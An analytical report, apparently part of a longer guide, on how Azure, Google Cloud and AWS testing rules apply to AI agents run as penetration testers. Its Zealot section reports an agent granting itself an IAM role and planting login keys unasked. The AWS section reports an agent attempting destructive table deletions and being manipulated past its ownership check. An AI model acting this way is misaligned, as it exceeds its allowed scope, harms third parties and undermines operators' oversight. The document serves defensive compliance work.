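Azure Functions and Azure Websites run many customers' code in containers meant to keep each customer's code separate. Microsoft encourages testers to try to break out of these containers. If they succeed, they must report the flaw and stop immediately, or "cease digging deeper" in the words of the May 2024 rules.

A human tester who breaks out of a container will usually realise that the next command would run on Microsoft's machine, perhaps next to another customer's data. An agent may not recognise that it has escaped, because the inside of a container can look much like the machine underneath. If it is looking for the shop's database, it may treat the new machine as one more place to search. It can run several commands before a person has finished reading the alert. If the operator runs several agents that share their findings, another may exploit the same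 flaw after the first has stopped.

Network blocks and permission boundaries are little help here, because the operator does not control Microsoft's side of the break-out. The operator can, however, make the tool that sends the agent's commands wait for a person's approval after each one. But Microsoft doesn't require anyone to attempt a break-out, so it is simpler to exclude break-outs from the agent's scope and test for them separately, with a person watching. As a backstop, the tool can end the run if a reply contains the name of a machine that is not the shop's.

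Testers must also immediately report any other flaw they find in Microsoft's online services, and may not exploit it beyond an initial proof of concept. An operator who leaves an agent running overnight can report flaws immediately only if the agent's findings reach someone who is awake.

### How far an agent may go after breaking in

Operators use agents partly to find chains like the one in the earlier attack on the shop, where the flaw in the web server mattered because it led to one role, then to another and then to the database. But Microsoft's examples of prohibited activity include "any post-compromise or post-exploit actions", such as listing internal files, dumping secrets, running additional code and lateral movement (going from one system to another). The rules make no exception for the tester's own systems, but in its Azure guidance Microsoft describes the same ban as applying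 to actions against Microsoft's assets.

If the ban covers everything on Azure, the shop's agent may show that the web server exposes its credentials, but must then stop. It may not use them to read the invoices or to find out whether they lead to the backup role. Instructing the agent to chain weaknesses would therefore be instructing it to break the rules. It could still look for each weakness separately and leave a person to work out how they connect, without testing the connections.

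If the ban covers only Microsoft's own assets, the agent may follow the chain to the end as long as every link belongs to the shop. It must stop only if a link turns out to be a flaw in Azure itself.

The wider ban fits the literal text better, and the authoritative source takes precedence over a summary. Microsoft's rules apply to all infrastructure that it owns or manages, which arguably includes the machine that a rented server runs on. Its bounty guidelines, updated on 20 November 2026, also state without qualification that the rules prohibit "post-exploitation activity".

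But those guidelines are for people looking for flaws in Microsoft's products. The list of prohibited activities also starts by discussing vulnerabilities in Microsoft's online services, which testers must report through Microsoft's portal. The shop has no reason to report permissions it set carelessly there. Microsoft defines a penetration test as a test that identifies and exploits weaknesses, and its general ban on compromising data or property applies only when the owner hasn't given written consent.

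The history of the guidance supports the same reading. In April 2026, Microsoft's guidance named three standard tests and banned denial of service, but didn't discuss red teams. Microsoft later added a section on them, when the rules already contained the post-exploit ban. That section would make little sense if every red team had to stop after its first break-in.

The narrower ban is therefore much more likely to be what Microsoft intends. An operator who plans a long chain should still ask Microsoft to confirm this in writing, or at least save a dated copy of the guidance.

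Even under the narrower ban, the agent has to distinguish the shop's mistakes from Microsoft's. If it requests a password from the shop's vault and receives it because the shop gave the server too much access, it may continue. If the vault returns a password that the server has no permission to read, the agent has found a flaw in Azure and must stop. The request succeeds in both cases, and an agent instructed to chain weaknesses will tend to use the password either way. The operator can have a program compare each successful request with the permissions the shop has set, and pause the run if those permissions should have blocked it.

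### AI as a target and as a tester

The rules use "agents" in the older legal sense of people and firms that act for the owner, such as security consultancies. Both the rules and the Azure guidance mention AI only as a target, and neither has a clause on AI as the tester. In the rules, Microsoft encourages testers to try to bypass an AI system's restrictions but prohibits them from extracting training data or model weights. The Azure guidance refers readers to material on attacking language models.

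Microsoft's definition of penetration testing refers to "authorized security experts", but Microsoft probably didn't intend the phrase to ban AI agents. Its rules apply to "any individual or entity conducting security testing", which here means the operator, and they cover scanning with automated tools. The person who sets up the agent and is responsible for it can be the expert, though an operator with no security training fits the description less well.

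Microsoft's bounty guidelines require researchers to verify anything they produce with AI tools, and allow Microsoft to remove those who submit many reports that no human has checked. Its Product Terms make customers responsible for the design, development and use of any AI agent they create with Microsoft's AI services. Neither document covers what an agent may attack or when it must stop.

Microsoft nevertheless has its own testing agent. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) described the Web App Pen Test Agent, which tests authorised web applications for exploitable weaknesses and is part of the company's Perception security platform. In a separate announcement, Microsoft (2026) said that security teams approve critical actions on the platform. The agent was not among those that *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) listed as generally available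 the next day.

Microsoft tested the agent on the research lab Incalmo's benchmark of 175 tasks in 30 modified web applications. The agent passed 91.0 percent of the tasks that check whether an agent stays within set boundaries, compared with 50.0 percent for Terminus, a basic agent framework. It solved 31.0 percent of the ordinary tasks, compared with 15.2 percent for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which ran without the same guardrails.

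All three used the same model, GPT-5.5, so Microsoft attributes the differences to the design around it. This is encouraging for operators who rely on limits outside the model, and suggests that an agent can still be useful under such limits. However, Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and tested it in web applications rather than Azure accounts. The agent also failed about one boundary test in eleven, and a single failure is enough to break the secrets clause.

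### Interruptions and abuse notices

Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt valid tests and to respond to anything that appears malicious, regardless of intent. The April 2025 rules added that Microsoft would not switch off its automatic defences for a test. A test may therefore be unable to finish even with the owner's written consent.

A human tester who suddenly loses the connection will wonder whether Microsoft cut it. An agent may treat the loss as an ordinary fault, or as a defence to get round, and carry on from another server, which would look to Microsoft like an intruder dodging a block. The operator should set the tool to end the run after an unexplained disconnection. Somebody then has to check for anything the agent didn't have time to undo, such as a test account or a changed setting.

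If an abuse notice arrives for activity that followed the rules, Microsoft tells the tester to reply with the customer's authorisation and a description of the in-scope activity. Much of that description can come from the plan in a conventional test, but with an agent it has to come from the log, which should record the time, source address and target of every command. If the log shows that the agent left its scope, the authorisation does not cover the out-of-scope activity, and the tester should say so in the reply.

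Under the Product Terms, Microsoft suspends a service for breaches of the acceptable use policy only as far as reasonably necessary. It gives reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately.

A suspension can still be difficult to undo. In a March post, *Buisness Account Disabeled by Microsoft for Policy issues?*, Pittman (2026) reported that an automated check had disabled a company's subscription while the company was testing its software. Pittman blamed rapid connection attempts by the company's own security code. The portal blocked new support tickets, and 15 phone calls led to only one conversation, which ended when the line dropped. Ten days after the post, a Microsoft moderator advised Pittman to request a manual review from any tenant still accessible.

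Nobody confirmed Pittman's explanation, and the company was not running a penetration test. But agents also make rapid connections, so an operator should keep the consent letter, the logs and a second way to reach Microsoft support outside the subscription where the agent runs.

### Attacks launched from Azure

An operator might also run an agent on an Azure server and aim it at a system elsewhere, such as a client's website on AWS. In May 2024, *Acceptable use regarding utilizing Azure services to perform penetration testing* (cmiller, 2024) asked whether this was acceptable if the client had approved. A Microsoft employee recommended against it because third parties could be involved. The current guidance does not include this advice. Microsoft now says the rules of engagement still apply and the use of Azure remains subject to the subscription terms.

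The agent in this example therefore needs the client's written consent and must follow both AWS's and Microsoft's rules. Microsoft's bans on strangers' secrets and excessive traffic apply even though the target is outside Azure. Microsoft also prohibits phishing through its services, even at the client's request, so an agent on an Azure server may not email the client's staff a fake login page as an exercise.

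If an agent's model runs on one of Microsoft's AI services, some of Microsoft's terms apply even when the attack traffic comes from outside Azure. The acceptable use policy covers those services, and Microsoft may use automated classifiers to detect violations and limit the customer's access. The operator could therefore lose the model halfway through a test.

If an agent on an Azure server attacks the wrong company, that company may see only an Azure address. It can report the attack through Microsoft's *Abuse Report* portal, which has separate categories for password guessing, denial of service and malware. Microsoft would then learn of the test from the victim, and the operator's consent letter would cover a different company.

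## Google Cloud: a short rule and an agent experiment in a Google project

Google Cloud's rule on penetration tests is one short answer in its *Cloud Security FAQ*. Customers do not have to notify Google before they test their own cloud infrastructure, but they must follow the acceptable use policy (AUP) and the terms of service, and make sure that their tests affect only their own projects. Google asks anyone who finds a vulnerability to report it through its Vulnerability Reward Program.

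The rule has no list of services, no limit on traffic, no requirement to check tools and no instruction on when to stop. Most of the other limits on a test come from the AUP, which Google wrote for all its customers rather than for testers.

### Which clauses of the AUP matter to a tester

In the current AUP, Google prohibits customers from using its services to gain unauthorised access to them, or to disrupt or impair their use by customers and other authorised users. Customers also may not alter, disable, interfere with or circumvent any aspect of the services. They may not test or reverse-engineer the services to find limitations or vulnerabilities, "except as expressly permitted in the Agreement". More general clauses prohibit phishing, distributing viruses, illegal activity and violating other people's legal rights, so a customer can't use a Google server to break into a company's systems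 without that company's consent, wherever the systems are hosted.

Google added the clause on testing to its acceptable use policy on 13 October 2025 (Google, 2025) and kept it in the version of 9 February 2026 (Google, 2026). The version of 6 February 2023 prohibited disruption and interference but did not mention testing (Google, 2023), and the prohibitions were unchanged in the version of 1 July 2025 (Google, 2025).

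Google brought Workspace, its email and office software, under the same terms of service as its cloud platform on the day the clause appeared. The clause also covers attempts to evade "filtering capabilities", which makes more sense for an email service with a spam filter than for a rented server. Google may have had Workspace in mind, but the clause applies to all the services under the AUP.

Read broadly, it would cancel the permission in the FAQ, since any penetration test looks for vulnerabilities. The FAQ is probably older, because it still calls Workspace by its former name, G Suite. A help page is also unlikely to override a contract. But the two texts are compatible if the FAQ covers what the customer builds and the AUP covers what Google sells. On that reading, the shop from the earlier examples may test whether its web server can reach the backup program's permissions, but may not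 look for bugs in Google's IAM system.

AWS's rules appear to set the same limit, and an agent can exceed it just as easily on Google Cloud. An operator who wants an agent to look for flaws in Google's own services should check the reward programme's rules or ask Google first.

### Denial of service

Neither the FAQ nor any of these versions of the AUP mentions denial of service. A ban on it has to be inferred from the clause against disrupting or impairing the use of the services. The inference is strong if a test slows down other customers or the equipment they share.

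The clause applies less clearly if the shop is the only victim. The shop is also a customer, so the clause, read literally, could cover the shop's own server. But the shop may switch that server off, and under the FAQ, tests may affect the customer's own projects. The clause is probably meant to protect customers from each other. On this reading, the shop may send its own web server one odd request to see whether it freezes, a test that both AWS and Microsoft forbid.

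A flood of requests is riskier, because Google gives no threshold and the operator cannot know beforehand how much traffic other customers would notice. The operator therefore still needs to cap the agent's requests, and should ask Google before simulating a flood on purpose.

### Who answers for the agent

Google also prohibits customers from letting their end users or third parties break the AUP. If the shop hires a testing firm whose agent disrupts another customer's service, the shop can't simply blame the firm.

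The current AUP has a paragraph on AI agents, which the February 2026 version lacked. It applies the AUP to "AI Agents" as defined in Google's Service Specific Terms. These are goal-oriented AI systems or workflows that act for the customer, supervised or not, and that the customer creates, orchestrates or starts within one of Google's agentic AI services. A testing agent built with Gemini Enterprise would meet this definition. An agent that runs on the operator's laptop with another company's model would not, but the AUP would still apply to what it does on Google Cloud, because the operator is using Google's services through it.

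If an agent meets the definition, the customer is "solely responsible" for its actions, and is also responsible for deciding which data and systems it may reach and for supervising it in production. Google introduced terms for agentic services in April 2025 and defined them in early 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms and publishes machine-written summaries, Google extended the use restrictions in its main terms of service to AI agents in October 2026. The same change made the customer's duty to cover third parties' claims against Google also apply to breaches that involve agents. None of these terms addresses the use of an agent as a penetration tester.

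Google can suspend or terminate the services of a customer who breaks the AUP. ConductAtlas reports that customers have 24 hours to correct a violation before Google may suspend them. In an emergency, Google may suspend a project without warning. Google sends notices to the email address that the owner used to create the project, so someone should monitor that inbox while an agent runs.

When Google suspends a project, it shuts down running workloads and users lose access. An agent inside the project would also stop, perhaps halfway through a change. Its log might become unreachable too, so the operator should keep a copy outside the project, just as on Azure.

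### A rule about effects

AWS names the services that customers may test, and Microsoft names actions that testers must avoid. Google's FAQ mainly covers who may be affected by a test. A consultant, a scanner and an agent can all comply without Google having to define them. This approach also suits operators who want an agent to follow a chain of weaknesses to the end, because Google has no equivalent of Microsoft's ban on actions after a break-in. The agent may continue as long as every system in the chain belongs to the shop.

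The drawback is that Google's rule gives the operator no list to program into the agent. A small program can check a service's name against AWS's list before sending a command, but to apply Google's rule it would have to predict the command's effects.

Suppose the agent places fifty test orders on the shop's website, using ordinary requests to the shop's own server. The shop's software passes each order to a courier, whose booking system also runs on Google Cloud, and the courier schedules fifty collections. The test has now affected another Google Cloud customer's application, even though the agent never contacted the courier.

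Compliance with Google's rule depends on a test's actual effects, so luck plays a part. Another shop could run the same agent with the same care and comply only because it books its courier by phone. The FAQ makes no exception for unforeseen effects. It is also more lenient than Microsoft's rules when a test affects nobody else. If an agent guesses the name of a stranger's storage bucket and Google refuses the request, the stranger is probably unaffected. On Azure, the same guess would break the clause on other people's storage accounts. The Google customer could still breach the AUP, which prohibits using the services to gain unauthorised access.

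An operator can apply the rule to a particular project by listing every route through which an effect could leave it. These include links to other networks, permissions in other customers' projects, keys for outside services, email, and automatic messages to suppliers such as the courier. The operator can then close each route or connect it to a dummy. This takes some work, and someone has to repeat it when the project changes. But it depends on knowledge of the project, which the operator can get before the test, rather than on predicting the agent's next step.

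The rule protects Google's other customers but not the shop. An agent could delete the shop's only copy of its orders without affecting anything outside the shop's project, so the owner still has to define a scope that keeps the agent away from anything the shop can't do without.

### Zealot, an attacking agent in Google Cloud

On 23 April 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an experiment in which an AI system attacked a Google Cloud environment. Unit 42 wanted to find out whether AI could carry out a whole cloud attack or still needed a person at each decision.

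The system, called Zealot, consists of four agents. A supervisor holds the overall goal and a shared record of the machines, credentials and permissions found so far. It hands out tasks to three specialists:

- an infrastructure agent, which maps networks and looks for reachable machines
- an application security agent, which attacks web applications and collects credentials
- a cloud security agent, which uses those credentials to explore permissions and extract data.

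Each specialist sees only the supervisor's instruction for its next task and reports important findings back. The supervisor follows no fixed order of attack. In Unit 42's tests, the first account Zealot took over had few permissions, but the cloud agent discovered that its network was connected to another one. The supervisor sent the infrastructure agent back to scan the second network, where it found a vulnerable application that led to an account with much broader permissions.

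Unit 42 planted vulnerabilities in an isolated environment and ran Zealot there. In a prompt of a few short sentences, Unit 42 told Zealot that it was on a server in Google Cloud and that its mission would be complete once it had exfiltrated sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The prompt did not include any systems to avoid or any forbidden actions.

The infrastructure agent scanned its surroundings and found a server on the connected network running a web application. The application had the same kind of flaw as the shop's picture form, and the application security agent used it to make the application fetch credentials from Google's metadata service. The cloud security agent used those credentials to list the account's permissions and the BigQuery datasets, then picked a dataset with "production" in its label.

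Google denied access to that dataset. The agent then created a new storage bucket and exported the table into it. The export worked, but the account wasn't allowed to read the bucket, so the agent granted itself a role with read access and got the data.

daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack* puts the time from initial access to the removal of the data at two to three minutes. The figure is second-hand, as Unit 42's own account gives no total, and it leaves out the scanning that came before the first access. It is plausible, though, for a run that goes smoothly. An operator who planned to watch the alerts and step in would have very little time to do so.

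### Unrequested steps and human help

Unit 42 did not tell Zealot how to deal with the refusals, so the new bucket and the extra role were its own choices. The researchers were more surprised that, after compromising a server, Zealot added login keys to it without being asked, so that it could get back in later.

Unit 42's view that this is a sign of "emergent intelligence" and of agents that invent new attacks seems too strong, because intruders have long planted keys this way and a model could easily have learned the technique from public descriptions. But it hardly matters to an operator whether the idea was new. The prompt asked for data, but Zealot also changed who could log in to a server. After a real test, someone would have to find and remove that key, and the operator might not know to look for it.

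Zealot sometimes got into loops that people had to break. The infrastructure agent often settled on an "interesting" address and examined it thoroughly, when a human observer could see at once that it was irrelevant. Unit 42 intervened to save time and resources. SecurityWeek's *AI Can Autonomously Hack Cloud Systems With Minimal Oversight* concluded that such systems may still require some human oversight.

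Unit 42 did not publish a success rate or name the models it used. In SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42*, Heath Renfrow of the security company Fenix24 pointed out that Zealot used known techniques against a "pre-weakened environment", with a clear objective and sufficient tools. The experiment therefore shows that agents can complete such an attack, but not how often they would succeed against an ordinary company. The 951 agent attacks that the security firm Tracebit ran on AWS are better evidence of how runs vary. Zealot's unrequested steps still matter because even one in the wrong place could break Google's rule.

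### Zealot under Google's rule

Most of Zealot's steps affected only machines and settings that Unit 42 had prepared for the experiment. Several also used services that Google runs for all its customers.

| Step | What it touched | Under Google's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the connected network | Servers in the test environment | Allowed if Unit 42 controlled both networks |
| Exploiting the web application | Unit 42's own application | Allowed |
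| Collecting credentials | Google's metadata service | Ordinary use of the service |
| Listing datasets and exporting the table | BigQuery | Ordinary use, if the account had permission |
| Creating a bucket and granting a role | Google's storage and IAM services | Ordinary use, if the account had permission |
| Adding login keys | A server in the test environment | Allowed, but the change remains after the test |

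The metadata service worked as Google designed it, and the weakness was in the web application. Zealot therefore used the service without testing it for vulnerabilities, so the AUP's testing clause does not apply. The same is true of IAM when it granted the new role, provided the stolen account had permission to make the change.

The export is harder to classify because Google blocked the account from opening the dataset but then let it copy a table out. As with the password vault on Azure, the operator would have to check the account's permissions to tell a mistake in the customer's settings from a flaw in the provider's service. A mistake in the settings is much more likely in Zealot's case, since Unit 42 attributes the attack to misconfigurations. In its FAQ, Google asks testers only to report a flaw in its services, whereas Microsoft requires Azure testers to stop. The AUP still gives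 the operator a good reason to pause the agent, because continuing to use a flaw in BigQuery could count as circumventing the service.

The data's destination is less clear. Unit 42's diagram labels the bucket as attacker-controlled, and its list of security alerts for Zealot's behaviour includes one for data sent to a "foreign project". Unit 42 does not say who owned that project. If Unit 42 did, the effects stayed within Google's rule, because the FAQ refers to the customer's "projects" in the plural.

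A hired firm would have to be more careful, because if its agent copied the shop's orders into the firm's own project, the test would affect a project that does not belong to the shop. Google might not object, since the firm agreed to it, but the shop's customers might. The operator can avoid the problem by giving the agent a bucket inside the shop's project and filling the database with invented orders.

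### What kept the effects inside

Unit 42 calls the environment isolated but does not list the controls that isolated it. The prompt contained no boundaries, so any boundaries had to come from the environment.

In the test environment, Zealot followed the link between the two networks to another target. Google Cloud customers can also link their networks to those of other organisations, so in a real company the same kind of link might lead to a supplier. The same scan would then break Google's rule as soon as it affected the supplier's systems. Loops would also be more serious, because an agent stuck on an irrelevant address might probe the supplier's server for hours, rather than just wasting the operator's money.

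Putting an agent in a separate project is not enough to isolate it, because the project's servers may be able to reach the internet and its accounts may hold permissions in other projects. Before the test, the operator has to remove links to other people's networks, block outgoing traffic and check what each account can reach, including, as on AWS, any account the agent might take over.

The operator also has to put these limits where the agent can't remove them. Zealot gave itself a role when it lacked one, and an agent that controls a powerful enough account could reopen a blocked route in the same way. On Google Cloud, a company can set restrictions at the organisation level, above the project. An agent that takes over every account in the project can't lift them unless one of those accounts has administrative rights over the organisation.

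## AWS Security Agent: an autonomous tester sold by the provider

AWS sells a penetration-testing agent with built-in limits, whereas Unit 42 had to prepare an isolated environment before it could run Zealot. AWS (2025) released a preview of AWS Security Agent in one US region in December 2025 and made its penetration tests generally available on 31 March 2026. In June, AWS (2026) made them part of a larger security product, AWS Continuum.

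Customers need an AWS account to use AWS Security Agent, but the application they test can run on AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, another provider or their own servers. AWS therefore sells an agent that customers may use under its own testing rules and those of Microsoft and Google.

### What the agent tests

The agent attacks web applications. AWS lists 13 kinds of weakness it looks for, including server-side request forgery (the flaw in the shop's picture form) and SQL injection (in which a visitor slips database commands into a form). The list also includes privilege escalation, but in the sense of a website user reaching pages or functions meant for someone else, and it doesn't include IAM roles. The agent would probably find the flaw in the picture form, but AWS doesn't advertise the agent for discovering that the server's role can switch to the backup role. Zealot went much further into the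 cloud account.

The agent looks for chains of weaknesses within an application. In an example from AWS, an attacker posts a comment containing a script that steals an administrator's session, then uses the session to open a settings page that displays the database password. An ordinary scanner might report the comment flaw as a medium risk and miss the rest. AWS's agent can read the source code and design documents beforehand, which helps it work out what an attacker could reach with the stolen session.

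AWS advertises a success rate of 92.5 percent on CVE Bench, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. According to *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the agent achieved this with instructions written for a hacking contest and a grader that checked its progress after every tool call. Without either, it scored 80 percent. It scored 65 percent with an older model whose training data ended before the benchmark came out. The lower score may be because the newer model had memorised some answers or because the older one was weaker. Even at 65 percent, the agent's attacks work often enough that its limits matter.

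AWS charges $50 per task-hour and estimates that testing an average application takes about 24 task-hours, or $1,200. At that price, a customer can afford to test far more often than with a hired firm.

### From setup to report

To test the shop's website, an administrator first proves that the shop controls the domain. A user then enters the addresses to attack, and can exclude kinds of weakness or parts of the site, such as the page that deletes accounts. Excluding a page also excludes everything AWS finds under that page's address. A separate list covers services that the agent has to use but should not attack, such as the payment company Stripe.

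The shop also gives the agent logins for the site. AWS recommends creating new ones for the test, and its *Create a penetration test* advises giving them a typical user's access rather than an administrator's. With logins for several roles, the agent can check whether a customer can do things reserved for staff. Before starting the test, the user is supposed to confirm that the shop is authorised to test every target and has excluded destructive operations.

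The agent then signs in and runs a baseline scan, according to AWS News' *Inside AWS Security Agent* (2026). It explores the site broadly and uses it normally before trying to exploit anything. Specialised agents then look for particular kinds of weakness, and the plan changes in response to what the site returns.

The agent confirms a weakness by exploiting it. A conventional program checks the result where possible, and otherwise the agent repeats the steps independently. The report leaves out unverified findings by default and includes a severity score and instructions for reproducing each verified one. In May, AWS (2026) added scripts that customers can download and run to repeat an attack. The agent can also propose fixes in the shop's code repository, but anyone who can read the repository may then learn of the weakness before the shop has fixed it.

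Most runs finish within 16 hours. A person doesn't have to fill in the form for each one, because AWS's *Pentest* documents an interface that lets other software manage tests. AWS also publishes instructions that let AI coding assistants set up and run tests, in which it tells the assistant always to confirm that the user is authorised to test the target (AWS, 2026). The testing agent then relies on another AI model to check for permission, and the safeguard fails if that model doesn't ask.

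### What proof of ownership proves

*Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes the three kinds of proof that AWS accepts. The customer can add a code from AWS to the domain's public DNS records or put a file containing the code on the web server. For an application on a private network, AWS checks that the domain name resolves to a private address. AWS says this step helps to ensure authorisation, "protecting both you and AWS".

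When AWS stopped requiring approval for tests, it lost evidence of consent. The ownership check restores some of that evidence without manual review. If a customer mistypes an address, the check will usually fail and the agent will not attack the wrong system.

But the check shows control of a domain name or a web server, while the testing rules depend on who owns the systems behind it. If the shop verifies its main domain with a public record or a file, AWS automatically accepts all the subdomains. One of those subdomains may hold help pages that the shop rents from a software company and that run on the company's servers. A user could then add the help pages as a target without another check, although the shop cannot consent on the software company's behalf. The shop has to find out who runs each subdomain before listing it.

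A hired testing firm may have the owner's full consent but no control over the domain. The client can add the code for it. Otherwise, the firm can ask AWS support to verify the domain manually, and must explain why it is authorised to test. This exception is reasonable, but the check then depends on how carefully an AWS employee reads the explanation.

### Where the controls act

Proof of ownership decides which applications the agent may attack. Once a test is running, AWS and the customer have several other controls.

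| Control | Where it acts | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-impact attacks | The model's instructions | AWS |
| Velocity controls | AWS's system, outside the model | AWS |
| Block on other addresses | The network | AWS, using the customer's lists |
| Termination for abuse | AWS's monitoring | AWS |
| Stop button | The running test | Customer |
| Task-hour limit | The running test | Customer |

AWS instructs the agent to prove a weakness with as little impact as possible. If it finds a SQL injection, for example, it should read the database's version number rather than delete a table. This instruction is hard to enforce from outside the model, because both commands can reach the database through the same form. As a safeguard, the shop can remove the website's permission to delete tables, if the site works without it.

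The velocity controls limit how many calls the agent can make to a target. AWS describes its guardrails against excessive load as "deterministic", so they should hold whatever the model decides. AWS does not say what the limit is, and customers cannot lower it for a small server. AWS advises stopping the test if the shop's site slows down. A customer can run five tests at once, and AWS does not say whether the limit applies to each test or to all five together.

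The strongest of these controls is the network block, which stops requests to any address that is not on the customer's lists of targets and accessible services. If the agent found the bakery's storage key from the earlier Azure example, it could read the key but not use it to contact the bakery's account.

The network block gives little protection to services on the accessible list. The agent needs to reach Stripe to complete a purchase, for example, so the network has to let its requests through. AWS says the agent does not attack such services, but something other than the block has to ensure that. The block also does not cover requests from the shop's own server. When the agent tests the picture form, it tries to make that server fetch other addresses, and those requests leave from the shop's network, where the shop needs its own block.

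AWS also monitors attempts to reach addresses outside the targets. If it detects abuse, such as an attempt to test someone else's site, it ends every penetration test running in the account. Ending the tests limits the damage, but it happens after an attempt.

Customers can follow the test in its logs and stop it if it goes wrong. いわさ (2026), in *AWS Security Agent のペネトレーションテスト実行ログを CloudWatch Logs で確認してみた*, found that the stored logs contained the agent's reasoning and the full code it wrote, which was more than the web page showed. The logs are very useful for working out afterwards what happened. Using them to prevent harm is harder, because someone would have to read quickly for up to 16 hours and one bad command takes less than a second to run.

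In August, AWS (2026) began letting customers set a maximum number of task-hours. The count adds up work done in parallel, so ten simultaneous tasks would use a 20-hour limit in two hours. Without a limit, tests run to completion, according to the documentation of Pulumi, whose software sets up cloud resources. The limit is mainly for controlling costs. It restricts how long an agent can work, but doesn't prevent it from doing damage early in a test, such as deleting a table.

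### AWS's own warnings

Customers cannot see the agent's plan beforehand, because the agent develops it as it explores. AWS also calls the agent "stochastic", meaning its behaviour is partly random, and therefore does not guarantee that it will find and test every important part of an application. If a report lists no vulnerabilities, the agent may have never tested the page that contains one.

AWS also acknowledges that the guardrails may not prevent "unintentional or non-obvious business logic interactions". The fifty test orders that sent a courier to the shop would be an example. They are ordinary requests, sent to a permitted address at a modest rate, so neither the network block nor the velocity controls would stop them.

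For this reason, AWS recommends running the agent only in a pre-production environment, a copy of the application that real customers don't use. This is good advice if the copy shares nothing important with the original. If the copy still books real couriers or writes to the real database, the test can do the same damage as one run on the live application. The live system may also have mistakes that the copy lacks, so testing the copy is safer but less realistic.

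AWS is more cautious about the part of Continuum that fixes vulnerable code. That part starts in a "learn mode" with a person involved, and customers can automate more of the work as they gain confidence. AWS describes no similar stage for penetration tests. Human approval of critical actions, as on Microsoft's Perception platform, would help most with the actions that AWS now controls only through instructions to the model.

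### Richard Fan's findings

Security researcher Richard Fan found five vulnerabilities in AWS Security Agent, tl;dr sec reported in March 2026. One let users get past the ownership check and have the agent test public websites they did not own. Fan also got the agent to run commands inside its own environment and gained deeper access there than AWS intended.

The agent sometimes attacked harshly when a gentler method would have revealed whether the weakness existed. It tried to delete database tables, which AWS gives as an example of what the agent should avoid. AWS's current guidance is from August 2026, so AWS may have strengthened the instruction after Fan's tests. If the instruction was already in place during the tests, the agent did not always follow it.

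Fan also built an application that exposed its users' passwords, and the agent copied them into its report. Such a report can itself leak passwords, especially since customers can export it and pass it to developers or auditors. The logs may also contain the passwords, because they store the site's responses. A shop can avoid most of this problem by filling the test copy with invented users.

Fan discussed four of the five vulnerabilities and withheld the fifth, which AWS had not yet fixed. This suggests that AWS had already fixed the other four, but tl;dr sec does not say how, or whether AWS also changed how the agent chooses methods and writes reports. *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), a July article from the security advisory firm IANS, also contains no response from AWS. AWS removes sensitive values from the verification scripts it introduced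 in May, but it did not announce the same change for the reports.

AWS disclosed a separate problem in September in *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026). A plug-in for the agent did not check who owned a storage bucket, so an attacker might have obtained a customer's source code and any credentials stored with it. Version 1.1.0 of the plug-in is not affected. As in Fan's case, AWS's software had trusted a resource without properly checking who owned it.

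The failed ownership check is Fan's most serious finding for the testing rules because it let the agent attack people who had never agreed to a test. Several other controls depend on the same check. The network block allows requests to approved targets, and the monitoring looks for requests to anything else. Once AWS has approved the wrong site, the block allows an attack on it and the monitoring doesn't flag it.

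Fan concluded that website owners can do little to protect themselves and depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards. That seems right about preventing such a test, but an owner who notices one can still block the traffic and report it. Advisers at IANS recommend enforcing the scope outside the model and confirming ownership again before every target and action, since a domain can change hands after the first check. AWS was already enforcing the scope outside the model, and Fan's results show that this fails when the list of permitted targets is wrong.

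An honest customer is unlikely to cause a wrong result in the check by accident. But passing the check does not prove authorisation, and AWS does not claim that it does.

### How the agent fits AWS's testing policy

The tool clause in AWS's older testing policies required customers to make any denial-of-service capability in a tool harmless and to validate this before the test. AWS's own agent writes tools during a test and follows a plan that nobody can preview. AWS evidently thinks such an agent can be acceptable if it can reach only certain addresses at a limited rate.

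This supports the more lenient reading of the clause, under which an external limit can make an agent harmless. The support is indirect because AWS's guidance on the agent refers only to the acceptable use policy, not to the clause, and AWS may trust its own limits more than a customer's. A customer who runs another agent with only a written instruction to avoid flooding cannot cite AWS's product as a precedent, because AWS does not rely on instructions to prevent flooding.

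Customers may find it harder to validate AWS's agent than one they built themselves. They do not control the machine it runs on, so they cannot run a flooding program there to test the velocity controls. They can run the agent against a spare application and count its requests, but that only shows how it behaved on that occasion. Otherwise they have to rely on AWS's own assurances, which are not independent validation.

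AWS would look unreasonable if it punished a customer for a failure of AWS's own velocity controls. Still, a trial run on a spare copy costs little, and the customer should keep the results. A rate limit in front of the shop's website would be better, since the shop can set the limit and test it directly.

### When the target is on another cloud

AWS makes customers responsible for having authorisation to test "all systems that may be affected", a broader group than the listed targets. These could include systems run by the courier, the help-page company and the site's hosting provider.

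So if the shop's website runs on Azure, the shop has to follow Microsoft's rules even though AWS built and runs the agent. Passing AWS's ownership check does not replace the written consent that Microsoft expects when an outside firm does the test. The shop also has to turn Microsoft's rules into settings that AWS offers, and some of the rules do not fit those settings well.

Neither Microsoft nor AWS gives a figure for its traffic limit, so the shop can't compare the two and needs its own rate limit on the Azure side.

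Other people's secrets are harder to control. The network block may prevent the agent from using the bakery's key, but Microsoft also forbids retrieving it, and an agent that retrieves the key might copy it into the report and the logs. The shop should search its website and code for other people's keys before the test.

The agent also confirms weaknesses by exploiting them, then looks for ways to chain them together. The narrower reading of Microsoft's ban on actions after a break-in allows this as long as the chain stays in the shop's own application. But if the site runs on Azure Functions, a successful command injection lets the agent run commands in a container on infrastructure shared with other customers. The shop can exclude command and code injection from the automated test and have a person check for them separately.

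On Google Cloud, the network block helps keep the test within the shop's own projects, but it does not stop effects that the shop's software passes on to others. Google's paragraph on AI agents probably does not apply to AWS's agent, which runs outside Google's agentic services, but the shop still has to follow the rest of the acceptable use policy.

The contract with AWS gives customers little protection if something goes wrong. The May service terms (AWS, 2026) require customers to comply with the technical documentation and to ensure that their use of AWS's AI services is lawful, so they are contractually bound to follow the instruction to obtain authorisation. AWS also warns that its AI services are not intended for use with critical systems whose failure could injure people or damage property, and it holds customers liable if they use them there. A hospital should therefore be especially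 careful about what its test copy is connected to.

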